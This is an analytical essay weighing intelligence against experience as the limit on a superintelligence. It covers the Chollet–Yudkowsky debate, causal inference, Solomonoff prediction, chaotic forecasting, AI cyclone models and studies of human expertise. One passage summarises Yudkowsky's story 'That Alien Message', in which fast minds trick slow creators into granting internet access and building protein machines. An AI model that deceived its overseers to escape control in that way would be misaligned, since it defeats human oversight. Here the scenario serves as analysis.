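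Narayanan and Kapoor say that much of the knowledge inside organizations is also tacit. An AI system may have to learn it separately in each industry, and for complex tasks in each organization, while privacy concerns keep it from sharing what it has learned. That would weaken one of Bostrom's best arguments, that copies of a digital mind can pool their experience. Pooling should work well for driving, since every car has to stop at a red light, but less well for knowing which of a company's customers will accept a late delivery.

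### Speed and power

Critics can accept that a machine will be extremely intelligent and still question how much it could achieve. Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, writes in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* that Bostrom assumes intelligence is a single quantity that can grow almost without limit, that a large gain in it brings an equally large gain in power, and that enough of it brings something close to omnipotence. Davis accepts none of these assumptions, and asks whether a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. He also argues that if one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long.

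Rob Bensinger replied in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that Bostrom never claimed omnipotence and used a single scale only to simplify. The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need such a scale. Bensinger quotes a version by the philosopher David Chalmers that uses programming ability instead: if people can build a system that programs better than they do, that system can build one that programs better still, and other reasoning abilities may improve along with it. Bensinger leaves open how closely the other abilities would follow.

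On speed, he answers that saving time is what makes a fast machine powerful. Like Kurzweil, he thinks that minds a million times as fast as ours could make a century of intellectual progress in an hour. To illustrate the possible effect, he imagines someone who travels a thousand years into the past with all the knowledge and technology of the twenty-first century, and who could conceivably become dominant there.

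The time traveller is a poor analogy for a fast thinker, because she brings back the results of every experiment performed in the intervening thousand years, as well as the finished machines. A mind that thinks for a thousand subjective years in an afternoon has only an afternoon's worth of new observations. Bensinger, who is on the other side of the argument, partly concedes this in a footnote, where he writes that if a breakthrough requires a massive particle accelerator, the resources to build it may limit progress more than the AI's thinking speed. Kelly also uses the example of a collider.

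Davis's remark about waiting is also a weak objection. A system that saves time has an advantage wherever people are competing or a deadline matters, even if a slower one could eventually do the same work. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's rain is useless if it takes a week to produce.

### Can a brain improve on its own?

François Chollet, whose formula for intelligence includes experience, had earlier published an essay on building a superintelligence, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued, as quoted in Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI, that intelligence cannot grow inside a brain in a jar, because a mind develops together with its senses, its body and its surroundings. He added that children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, do not develop human intelligence, and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He compared improving only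 the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

Yudkowsky does not think wild children show that culture has to supply all this information. Human children have almost always grown up among other people, so evolution would not have favored an ability to develop without company. He also thinks the range of human ability is too narrow to show much about what is possible, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not show that no human could walk on the Moon.

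His main reply is that a need for some experience isn't a need for a lot of it. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin that may be biased:

probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

Suppose the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. Before any tosses, the rule gives heads a probability of 50 per cent. After 12 tosses with 9 heads, it gives 10 ÷ 14, or 71 per cent. After 200 tosses with 146 heads, it gives 147 ÷ 202, or 73 per cent. A rival who knew the right figure from the beginning would predict much better only in the first few tosses. If the coin landed heads 7 per cent of the time instead, the rule's estimates would approach the right figure just as well, but a rival with a fixed belief in 73 per cent would keep predicting badly.

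Yudkowsky is right that Chollet needs further evidence to get from the claim that a learner needs "some" experience to the claim that it needs "a lot". But the coin example doesn't show that a little is enough either, because the time each observation takes matters as much as the number of observations. Two hundred tosses take a few minutes. If each observation were instead a patient whose outcome took five years to appear, the same learner would need five years to follow 200 patients at once, and 1,000 years to follow them one at a time.

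Chollet also claimed that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but could still use computers, progress might become 50 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that would require thinking to make up about 98 per cent of the work, a high share for a field that spends so much time running experiments. He expects the researchers to adapt by choosing smaller experiments that finish sooner, which works if small experiments are a good guide to large systems.

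Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about what the history of progress shows. Chollet believed that civilization already improves its own problem-solving, but that science still advances at a roughly steady rate. In a podcast, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he accepts that self-improvement is real but says that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people find ways around their bottlenecks. He agrees that recent science has been closer to linear, and blames bureaucracy. Economic growth does show that bottlenecks can be overcome, but this has taken many people many years, so it is weak evidence that a machine could do it in a week.

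The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this subject in 2008, argues that the obstacle lies in the mind itself. In his view, "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which uses many skills that somebody or something had to develop. A system that is good at everything would need thousands of good components, so no single insight could improve them all at once. He compares expecting one project to invent superintelligence to expecting, in the year 1000, that one blacksmith could forge industry by himself, when industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

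Language models support part of Hanson's argument, because they depend on an enormous amount of content that millions of people accumulated. But no team had to build the components one by one, since a single training method can produce skill in translation, programming and law from the same collection of text. His argument is therefore stronger for skills that have left few records, which a project would still have to develop separately. Hanson was also arguing against the idea that one small project could overtake the rest of the world, and his argument allows for AI to improve quickly across many companies at once.

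### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor are unusual among the critics because their main argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products with it, and changing how people and organizations work, which is slower. In their view, benefits and risks come mainly from use, which spreads over decades.

Critics cite electricity as a historical example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors hardly affected productivity statistics. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor did not help a factory much. The gains came after owners had redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers. Owners had to experiment to learn how to do this, though a superintelligent adviser might have suggested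 the production line in the first year. Even then, they would have had to believe the advice, pay for new buildings and retrain everybody.

A medical example is just as hard to classify. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Use in real hospitals exposed this mistake, as Kelly would expect, but a more careful thinker could have spotted it by reasoning alone.

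In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful because of their knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, not with people working without it. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is due to chance.

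Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that evolution on the African savannah never selected people for accuracy in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed their point that human ability comes from tools and training and isn't fixed by biology. They added that the limit moves when better data, such as better polls, are available. A contest between AI systems and well-equipped human teams would do more to settle this than either argument. If the remaining error is due to chance, experience can't reduce it any more than intelligence can, just as practice doesn't help anyone predict the toss of a fair coin.

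The guide also explains why the original essay said so little about AI that improves itself. Many limits on AI are external, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. This is a good argument about hospitals and courts, but it applies less obviously to building a superintelligence, where the external limits are mostly chips, electricity and data. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that many of the limits should be external, which makes them partly a matter of policy.

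Their position on self-improvement has since become more cautious. In the 2025 guide, they said they did not think it would lead to superintelligence, but admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave self-improving AI as the example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization that will gather evidence on self-improvement and bottlenecks. They still expect human and organizational change to limit the pace more than AI capabilities do.

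### How much would more intelligence help?

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay takes a position between Kurzweil's and Kelly's. He asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, which differ by field, so he does not have to decide whether intelligence or experience matters more in general.

| Field | How more intelligence could help | What else limits progress |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | It could produce more of the rare discoveries that open up whole areas of research | Cells and animals develop at their own speed, and trials and approval take time |
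| Neuroscience and mental health | It could produce better tools and theories, partly from the study of artificial networks | The same delays, and the difficulty of experimenting on living human brains |
| Economic development | It could supply better technology and better plans | Corruption, weak institutions and the complexity of economies |
| Peace and government | It could help whichever side uses it well | Opponents have AI too, and people have to agree |
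| Particle physics | It might speed up the building of a larger accelerator | Too little data to choose between existing theories |

Amodei is most optimistic about biology, where he expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He reasons that much of the progress comes from a few broadly useful discoveries, perhaps one a year, and that the same people often make several of them, which suggests to him that talent is scarce. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

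CRISPR is a less clear example than he suggests, because biologists spent part of those years doing experiments to learn what the system does in bacteria. Even a brilliant reader of the 1987 literature would not have known that it cuts DNA. Still, a tenfold acceleration is a much more modest claim than the million-fold claims based on comparing computer chips with neurons, and it leaves years for experiments.

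Kapoor and colleagues link to Amodei's prediction as an example of the belief that superintelligence will obliterate such bottlenecks. That seems unfair, because Amodei lists five kinds of limit in his essay and expects some projects to have a minimum duration. The real disagreement is about how fast the limits will loosen. Amodei thinks intelligence will make it possible to get round many of them within a decade, while Narayanan, in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), expects the transformation to take decades.

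Amodei is less confident about poverty than about disease, because economic growth depends heavily on what people and governments will accept. He comes close to agreeing with Kelly about particle physics. He writes that physicists already have plenty of ingenious theories, and that it isn't clear that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better without more data from accelerators.

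## What can thought settle without new experience?

Some problems are hard because the answer takes too much calculation, and others because nobody has the necessary facts. A salesman who wants the shortest route around thirty cities already knows every distance, so in principle he could find the route by calculation alone. Kelly's physicists without a collider lack facts. If two theories both fit everything anyone has observed, more thought won't make those observations favor one over the other. More intellectual capacity would help the salesman directly, but it can help the physicists only to choose a better measurement or to notice something in the measurements they already have.

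### Problems that need only computation

The obvious way to find the shortest round trip is to add up the length of every possible one, which soon becomes hopeless.

| Cities | Possible round trips | Time at a billion trips a second | Time on a machine a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 0.0002 seconds | Less than a billionth of a second |
| 20 | 6 × 10^16 | 2 years | 1 minute |
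| 30 | 4 × 10^30 | 140 trillion years | 140 million years |

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern answers several writers who think growth of this kind rules out a rapid intelligence explosion. One of them, the technologist Ramez Naam, supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. On that assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could do better by copying itself, and that Naam's argument depends on the AI never getting more computers.

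A travelling salesman can also find the shortest route without checking every one. If the route through the first six stops is already longer than the best complete trip found so far, he can discard every trip that begins that way. Programs using refinements of such methods have found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 stops. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

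These successes don't contradict the mathematics. When computer scientists call a problem hard, they usually mean that no known method finds the exact answer quickly in every case, including cases deliberately made difficult. Real maps are seldom that difficult, and a haulage company will accept a route a few kilometres too long. Gwern lists other ways around the difficulty, such as using random choices and tolerating a small risk of error, or changing the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow barcodes on the floor. One planning program solved a test problem about satellites, with almost 20 million yes-or-no variables, in 14.5 seconds.

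The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, observes that robots wouldn't need perfect methods to defeat humanity, only better rules of thumb than the ones we got from evolution. Chess shows how much better rules of thumb can help. Nobody can calculate a whole game from the opening position, but a leading chess program in 2016 would score about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, their ratings imply, and win about 499 out of 500 five-game matches.

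A commenter in *Complexity no bar to AI*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, replied that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially for approximate answers to average cases. One of the commenter's examples of a hard problem is simulating quantum mechanics, which matters here because Kurzweil hopes that simulations will eventually replace clinical trials. Physicists have had the equations that govern the atoms in a cell for about a century, but no computer can solve them exactly for a large molecule. Biologists often find it easier to measure how a protein behaves than to calculate it. Experiments can therefore be necessary in practice even where the missing knowledge could in theory be calculated. This seldom happens in mathematics, where AI systems have recently proved famous conjectures without observing anything new.

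### What computation cannot supply

Suppose a survey measures how much people exercise, X, and how cheerful they are, Y. The researchers express X on a scale that gives it a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Exercise might make people cheerful:

Y = 0.5X + noise

where the noise is also normal, has a variance of 0.75 and has nothing to do with X. The variance of Y is then 0.5² × 1 + 0.75 = 1, and its covariance with X, which measures how strongly the two vary together, is 0.5.

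But perhaps cheerful people are more willing to exercise. In that case Y is the standard normal variable, and X = 0.5Y + noise, again with a noise variance of 0.75. The variance of X is 1 and the covariance is 0.5, as before. The averages, variances and covariance fully determine a joint normal distribution, so the two models produce identically distributed data, and even a survey of ten billion people couldn't distinguish them.

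A doctor could find out by choosing people at random and getting them to exercise at level 2. If exercise causes cheerfulness, their average cheerfulness will be 0.5 × 2 = 1. If cheerfulness causes exercise, the doctor has overridden that effect, and the average will stay at 0. A third possibility is that good health makes people both cheerful and active, and neither directly affects the other. To distinguish this from the second model, the doctor would need another experiment that somehow sets people's cheerfulness.

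| Model | Average Y among people who happen to have X = 2 | Average Y after setting X to 2 | Average X after setting Y to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If two statisticians know only X and Y, the more intelligent one can't learn more from the survey than the other. She may do better if she can look at more variables. For example, rain and a lawn sprinkler both make grass wet, and in general they may be unrelated. But on mornings when the grass is wet, learning that it didn't rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on. If no hidden factor is involved, this pattern shows, without an experiment, that rain and the sprinkler are causes of the wetness and not effects of it. Noise that doesn't follow a bell curve can also help show which variable is the cause, and so can knowing which event came first.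 A superintelligence would probably find many such clues that people have missed in existing records, but some data sets don't contain any.

### How few experiments are enough?

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) calculates how many experiments it takes to discover every causal link among N variables. In each experiment, researchers set some of the variables at random and observe the rest. If they can set only one variable at a time, they need N − 1 experiments in the worst case, however well they choose the order. If they can set any number at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down to a whole number, are enough. For 1,024 variables, the two figures are 1,023 and 11.

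With eight genes, a biologist first sets genes 1, 2, 3 and 4 to random levels, then 1, 2, 5 and 6, then 1, 3, 5 and 7. For any pair of genes, at least one of these experiments sets one of the pair and leaves the other free. For example, the first experiment sets gene 3 but not gene 7. If gene 7 responds even after she has allowed for the other genes, gene 3 is a direct cause of gene 7. If it doesn't respond, either gene 7 affects gene 3 or there is no direct link between them. To find out whether a link exists, she runs a fourth experiment in which she sets nothing and only observes, which brings the total to log₂(8) + 1 = 4.

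To get the whole saving, the biologist needs both ideas and tools that can set many genes at once. If her tools can set at most 16 of the 1,024 genes at a time, she may need 191 experiments instead of 11. But she can plan all 11 in advance and run them at the same time. In research on ageing in mice, where every round takes years, running them at the same time could matter more than the number of experiments.

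The theorem simplifies real research. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that there are no hidden causes, feedback loops or sampling bias, and that the data show exactly which variables are independent of which. Living cells, however, are full of feedback loops. A trial with 30,000 patients also counts as only one experiment in the theorem. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that even with hidden causes, N experiments on single variables, or 2 log₂(N) experiments on several variables at once, would be enough. Prior knowledge can reduce the number, so a machine that had read the whole literature might start with most of the causal links already established.

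A researcher who has to find the one true hypothesis among a million may need 999,999 tests if she tests them one by one. If she can always think of a yes-or-no test that splits the remaining hypotheses in half, she needs only 20, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. If she can first rule out all but a thousand hypotheses by reading old journals, she needs ten of these tests.

If a million hypotheses are equally likely at the start, no mind could find the right one in many fewer than 20 yes-or-no tests on average. This is because, as Yudkowsky writes in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story with a commentary, one additional bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities. If each test gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the minimum rises to about 38 on average.

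Intelligence can reduce a million tests to twenty only if there are tests that split the possibilities. In a number-guessing game, guesses answered with "higher" or "lower" do this. But a safe with a million combinations stays shut whether five of the six digits are right or none are, so a genius who can only try combinations will need as many attempts as anyone else, though listening to the lock would work better if she could. Drug research is somewhere in between. A compound that works a little can suggest a better one, but many failed trials reveal little about what would have succeeded.

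### The ideal predictor

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised a predictor that, in a precise sense, makes nearly the best possible use of data. It starts with every program that could produce a stream of bits and gives a program of K bits a weight of 2^(−K), so it favors simplicity in the same way as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. As data arrive, it discards the programs whose output doesn't match and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote among the rest. No computer can run this procedure in full, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell whether a program will ever produce another bit. The predictor still helps separate the two limits, because it shows that even a mind with unlimited computation would have to wait for data.

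The predictor would need surprisingly little experience. If the data come from a program 8,000 bits long, about half a page of text, the predictor makes at most 8,000 mistakes, even if the data go on forever. A mistake here means giving the bit that actually comes next a probability of less than one half. Each mistake rules out programs that held more than half of the remaining weight. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, and their total can't fall below 2^(−8,000), the weight of the true program, which the predictor never discards. The total can therefore halve at most 8,000 times.

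Solomonoff proved a similar bound for data that involve chance:

Σ E[(M − μ)²] ≤ (ln 2 ÷ 2) × K(μ)

Here μ is the true probability that the next bit is a 1, given everything so far, and M is the probability that the predictor gives it. E is the average over all the data the true process could produce, the sum runs over every bit in the stream, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the process. If that program is 8,000 bits long, the expected squared errors add up to no more than about 2,800, however long the stream is. A webcam sends millions of bits in a few seconds. This is much better support than a coin-tossing example for Yudkowsky's claim that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot of it.

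But the bound doesn't limit when the predictor makes its mistakes. If a stream follows one rule for ten years and then switches to another, the first ten years may contain no sign of the switch. Also, 8,000 bits might be enough for some basic laws of physics, but a program that reproduces a video of a garden must also specify the position of every leaf. Finally, the bound covers only the data the predictor receives. Given the survey, Solomonoff's predictor would become as good as possible at predicting the next person's cheerfulness from their exercise, but it still couldn't predict how the doctor's experiment would turn out. Both models predict the survey equally well, so no amount of survey data changes their relative weights.

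### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* is an informal version of the case for the ideal predictor. Yudkowsky imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. They stop after about a month and a half, when they have sent 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. Ten years later another batch arrives. People work out that each batch is a grid, that the grids show objects in a five-dimensional space, and eventually what laws those objects obey. Much later, they realize that the senders are not very intelligent. They trick the senders into giving them internet access and get one sender to mix vials of proteins, which assemble into tiny machines. All this takes half a billion years on Earth but three days in the senders' world.

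Yudkowsky writes that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

His own plot suggests that new data is more valuable than the moral implies. After almost the entire planet had worked on the first grid for a decade, two theories of it remained viable. One was the five-dimensional picture, and the other treated the grid as a cellular automaton, in which simple rules turn each pattern into the next. The first 128 bits of the second grid, or about two minutes of flickering, contradicted every leading version of the automaton theory. The third grid forced a major revision of the laws of motion. Near the end, people learned a lot from the senders' physics papers, which described experiments that others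 had to perform.

In 2023, a physicist who writes as titotal examined the claim about the apple in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*. He agrees that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal, such as that the world has three dimensions and contains moving objects. After that, each frame adds less. An apple that accelerates downwards fits Newton's theory, but it also fits a ground that pulls on everything equally, or a camera on board an accelerating spaceship. Two apples that fall side by side don't visibly move towards each other, so the footage even seems to count against the idea that masses attract. Measuring that attraction takes a deliberate experiment, such as Henry Cavendish's in the eighteenth century, which used a very sensitive balance and a ball weighing about 160 kilograms, inside an enclosure that kept out draughts.

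After asking readers to study pictures of an apple and some grass, titotal reveals that both were computer graphics. The programs that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so a mind that had confidently deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

Yudkowsky could reply that he only said relativity would be under consideration. That is true of Solomonoff's predictor even before the first frame, because it gives some weight to every computable theory. But a theory with very little weight has almost no effect on its predictions. Suppose, for illustration, that Einstein's theory takes 500 more bits to state than Newton's. Einstein's would then start with 2^(−500) times the weight of Newton's, and could catch up only through data that it predicts better. At a webcam's precision both theories predict the same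 fall, so a billion frames would leave the ratio unchanged. Observations from a telescope would help more than greater intelligence. A real superintelligence could read centuries of astronomical records, and titotal expects that an AI with the same information as physicists could deduce the laws much faster than they did.

### Forecasting a chaotic world

Knowing the laws that govern a system isn't always enough to predict what it will do. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences at the start grow until they change the outcome. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, raised this as an objection to Bostrom. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes his argument that beyond a certain time the future becomes "too misty to compute any more" and more computing power doesn't help. Lawrence infers that there is probably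 a limit to how intelligent anything can be.

A simple formula links the range of a forecast to the quality of the measurements behind it. If errors double every *d* days, the forecast remains useful for about

T = d × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ measurement error)

For example, suppose errors double every two days, thermometers are accurate to 0.1 degrees, and a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 3.2 degrees. An error of 0.1 degrees reaches 3.2 degrees after five doublings, so forecasts are useful for up to ten days. Thermometers twice as accurate would add two days, and ones a thousand times as accurate would add only about twenty. In the real atmosphere the gain would probably be smaller, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large weather systems.

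Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply the same reasoning to a mind with as much memory and computation as it could want. Quantum physics rules out exact measurements, and chaos can magnify uncertainty about atoms until it affects things we can see. No intelligence can forecast past that point, so some abilities have an upper limit.

Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. His main evidence is a forecasting tournament in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The best volunteers, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 in the first year and 0.07 in the second, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5. The other volunteers scored 0.37 in the first year. The superforecasters also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately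 than the others did 100 days ahead, and they beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to secret data. Most superforecasters had no special expertise in the subjects.

Superforecasters evidently got more out of public information than other people did, and a machine that can keep track of hundreds of causes at once might get more still. But we can't tell from the tournament how much more accurate forecasts could become. Its results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will do little better than trained teams at forecasting elections.

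Hurricanes make a better test, because forecasters measure their errors in kilometres and have recorded them for decades. According to Google's *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, a leading hurricane specialist once wrote a paper suggesting that predictions of storms' paths might have reached their limit. He later called the results of a new AI model from Google DeepMind potentially revolutionary.

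Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, in which the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Progress on that scale used to take about a decade. Developers trained the model on almost 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. In the invented example above, forecasters would gain an extra day by making their thermometers' errors about 30 per cent smaller, but DeepMind gained it without better instruments. Its model uses a grid of points 28 kilometres apart, although experts had considered fine detail the key to predicting a storm's strength. Google DeepMind says nobody fully understands why the coarse grid is enough.

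Comparing two of the company's models shows more clearly how much the method contributed. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) compares the new method with GenCast, DeepMind's previous system, and reports an advantage of about 24 hours in tracking storms three to five and a half days ahead. The new model forecasts in six-hour steps, which removes some false jumps from the tracks, but a version with twelve-hour steps still beat GenCast in forecasts two or more days ahead.

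The improvement has held up in real hurricane seasons. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were as much as 30 per cent more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones. Their forecasts of storm strength were about equally accurate.

Storm strength is harder to predict, partly because the historical data are worse. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examines 53 storms and finds that DeepMind's method tracks them better than the leading European physics-based system, but predicts winds that are too weak. ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, understates the winds even more. A model trained on this record may learn its errors, and thinking harder about the record won't necessarily reveal them.

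People who know about an error in storm forecasts can correct it without waiting for new storms. AIFS, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), tracked storms well but badly underestimated their strength. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) report in *AIFS-TC* that the language model Claude Fable 5 designed and built a correction in a few hours, with a few instructions from one scientist. The corrected forecasts are competitive with the best in use. In some particularly difficult cases, the correction reduced the error from about 70 knots to 23, according to ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. Every system still underestimates the peak strength of some storms that strengthen rapidly.

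Lawrence was therefore right that a ceiling exists, but Sotala was right that people had not reached it. The specialist's paper is a reason not to mistake the limit of current methods for the limit of the data. Observations are still necessary. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center notes that physics-based models provided the baseline on which developers trained the AI models. Each new forecast also needs fresh readings from the atmosphere. Without them, a superintelligence could describe typical September weather but could not predict the weather next Tuesday.

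Someone who can't predict a chaotic system may still be able to get what she wants from it. *You can't predict a game of pinball* explains that pinball is chaotic, and that players often improve by keeping the ball away from the parts of the table where its path is hardest to predict. Gwern repeats a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, to the effect that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Superintelligence is not omniscience* likewise expects a capable planner to choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. A city with a strong sea wall, for example, has less need to know which week the storm will come. But its engineers do need to know what the wall will do to the currents and the beach, and like the doctor with the exercise survey, they may not be able to find out just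 by watching.

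## Does skill come from capacity or from practice, in people and in AI systems?

Psychologists have spent about a century trying to predict which job applicants will do well, and their results allow a direct comparison between ability and experience. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, combined 85 years of studies. Scores on tests of general mental ability, which resemble IQ tests, had a correlation of 0.51 with performance in the job. Years of experience in similar work had a correlation of only 0.18. (A correlation of 0 means that one quantity is no guide to the other, and 1 means that it is a perfect guide.)

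The figure for ability is probably too high. When employers hire high scorers, scores vary less among employees than among applicants, which hides part of the relationship between scores and job performance. Schmidt and Hunter raised their estimate to allow for this. Paul Sackett and colleagues objected in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that workers in most of the studies took the test after they were hired, and that their employers had chosen them on other grounds. Hiring had therefore done little to narrow the range of scores, so the correction inflated the estimate.

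| Predictor of job performance | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work itself | 0.54 | 0.33 |

On the newer figures, someone who scores higher than 84 per cent of her colleagues on an ability test can expect to do the job better than about 62 per cent of them. If she instead has more years of experience than 84 per cent of them, she can expect to do it better than about 53 per cent.

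In this comparison, ability predicts performance much better than years of experience do, but years are a crude measure of what somebody has learned, and most of the learning comes early. Schmidt and Hunter report that where nobody has more than five years in the job, experience correlates at 0.33 with supervisors' ratings. In the newer figures, a test of job knowledge also predicts performance better than a test of ability does. Schmidt and Hunter think ability matters mainly because able people learn the job faster and end up knowing more about it. That fits Chollet's formula, which multiplies capacity by experience.

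The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued in the 1990s that expertise comes from years of deliberate practice, meaning structured work on one's own weaknesses, rather than simply from time in a job. In 2014, Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies of about 11,000 people in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*. Practice accounted for 26 per cent of the differences in performance in games, 21 per cent in music and 18 per cent in sports, but only 4 per cent in education and less than 1 per cent in professions. It also accounted for more in predictable activities, such as running, than in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency. Ericsson replied that many of the studies counted hours that didn't meet his definition. The figure for professions may also be low because a manager, for example,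 may never find out whether a decision was right, whereas a chess player learns the result of every game.

People also differ a lot in how much practice they need. In *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness, and Starting Age in Chess* (2007), Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli asked Argentine players how long they had practised before they became masters. The answers ranged from about 3,000 hours to 23,600. Even the lowest figure equals three hours a day for almost three years.

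### A narrow range of minds

We can learn little about a superintelligence from these studies, because a correlation measures how much the existing differences between people matter. Yudkowsky's point about the narrow range of human ability also applies to experience, since nobody has practised surgery for 400 years. Every surgeon in a study was bright enough to get into medical school and has trained there, so the data include no untrained geniuses. Similarly, a basketball team of players three metres tall would be hard to beat, even though height is a poor guide to which professional player will score the most points.

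This caution means that Bostrom can't use ability's lead over experience as evidence about minds far above ours, and that Kelly can't cite the modest correlation of 0.31 to support his view. Comparing species gives a much wider range of capacity, which is why Bostrom and Kurzweil both begin with the human rise to dominance.

### Brains and accumulated culture

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people are not especially good at solving unfamiliar problems alone, and that they succeed because each generation learns skills from the last and adds a little, until the group knows far more than any member could work out.

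Some of his best evidence comes from explorers who died in places where local people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed for the Arctic with two well-equipped ships, and ice trapped them near King William Island. In 1848 the 105 surviving men abandoned the ships, and all of them died. The Netsilik Inuit, who had lived in the area for generations, knew how to find seals' breathing holes in the winter ice, make a harpoon that would hold a seal, and sew clothing warm enough for waiting at the holes. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik, and came home.

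Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior in 1861 although they were eating plenty of nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate. The Yandruwandha's way of preparing it removed a substance that destroys vitamin B1, but the explorers had copied only part of the process. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

Henrich's example of manioc is harder to dismiss than the case of starving men with a few months to live, who are arguably a poor test of what intelligence can do. The bitter varieties of this root contain cyanide, and the Tukanoan people of the Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days to make it safe. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so an intelligent newcomer would probably conclude that the other steps were superstition. She might then poison herself slowly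 for years before any symptoms appeared. Ingenuity couldn't make those symptoms appear sooner, but someone who knew chemistry could test the food for cyanide in an afternoon.

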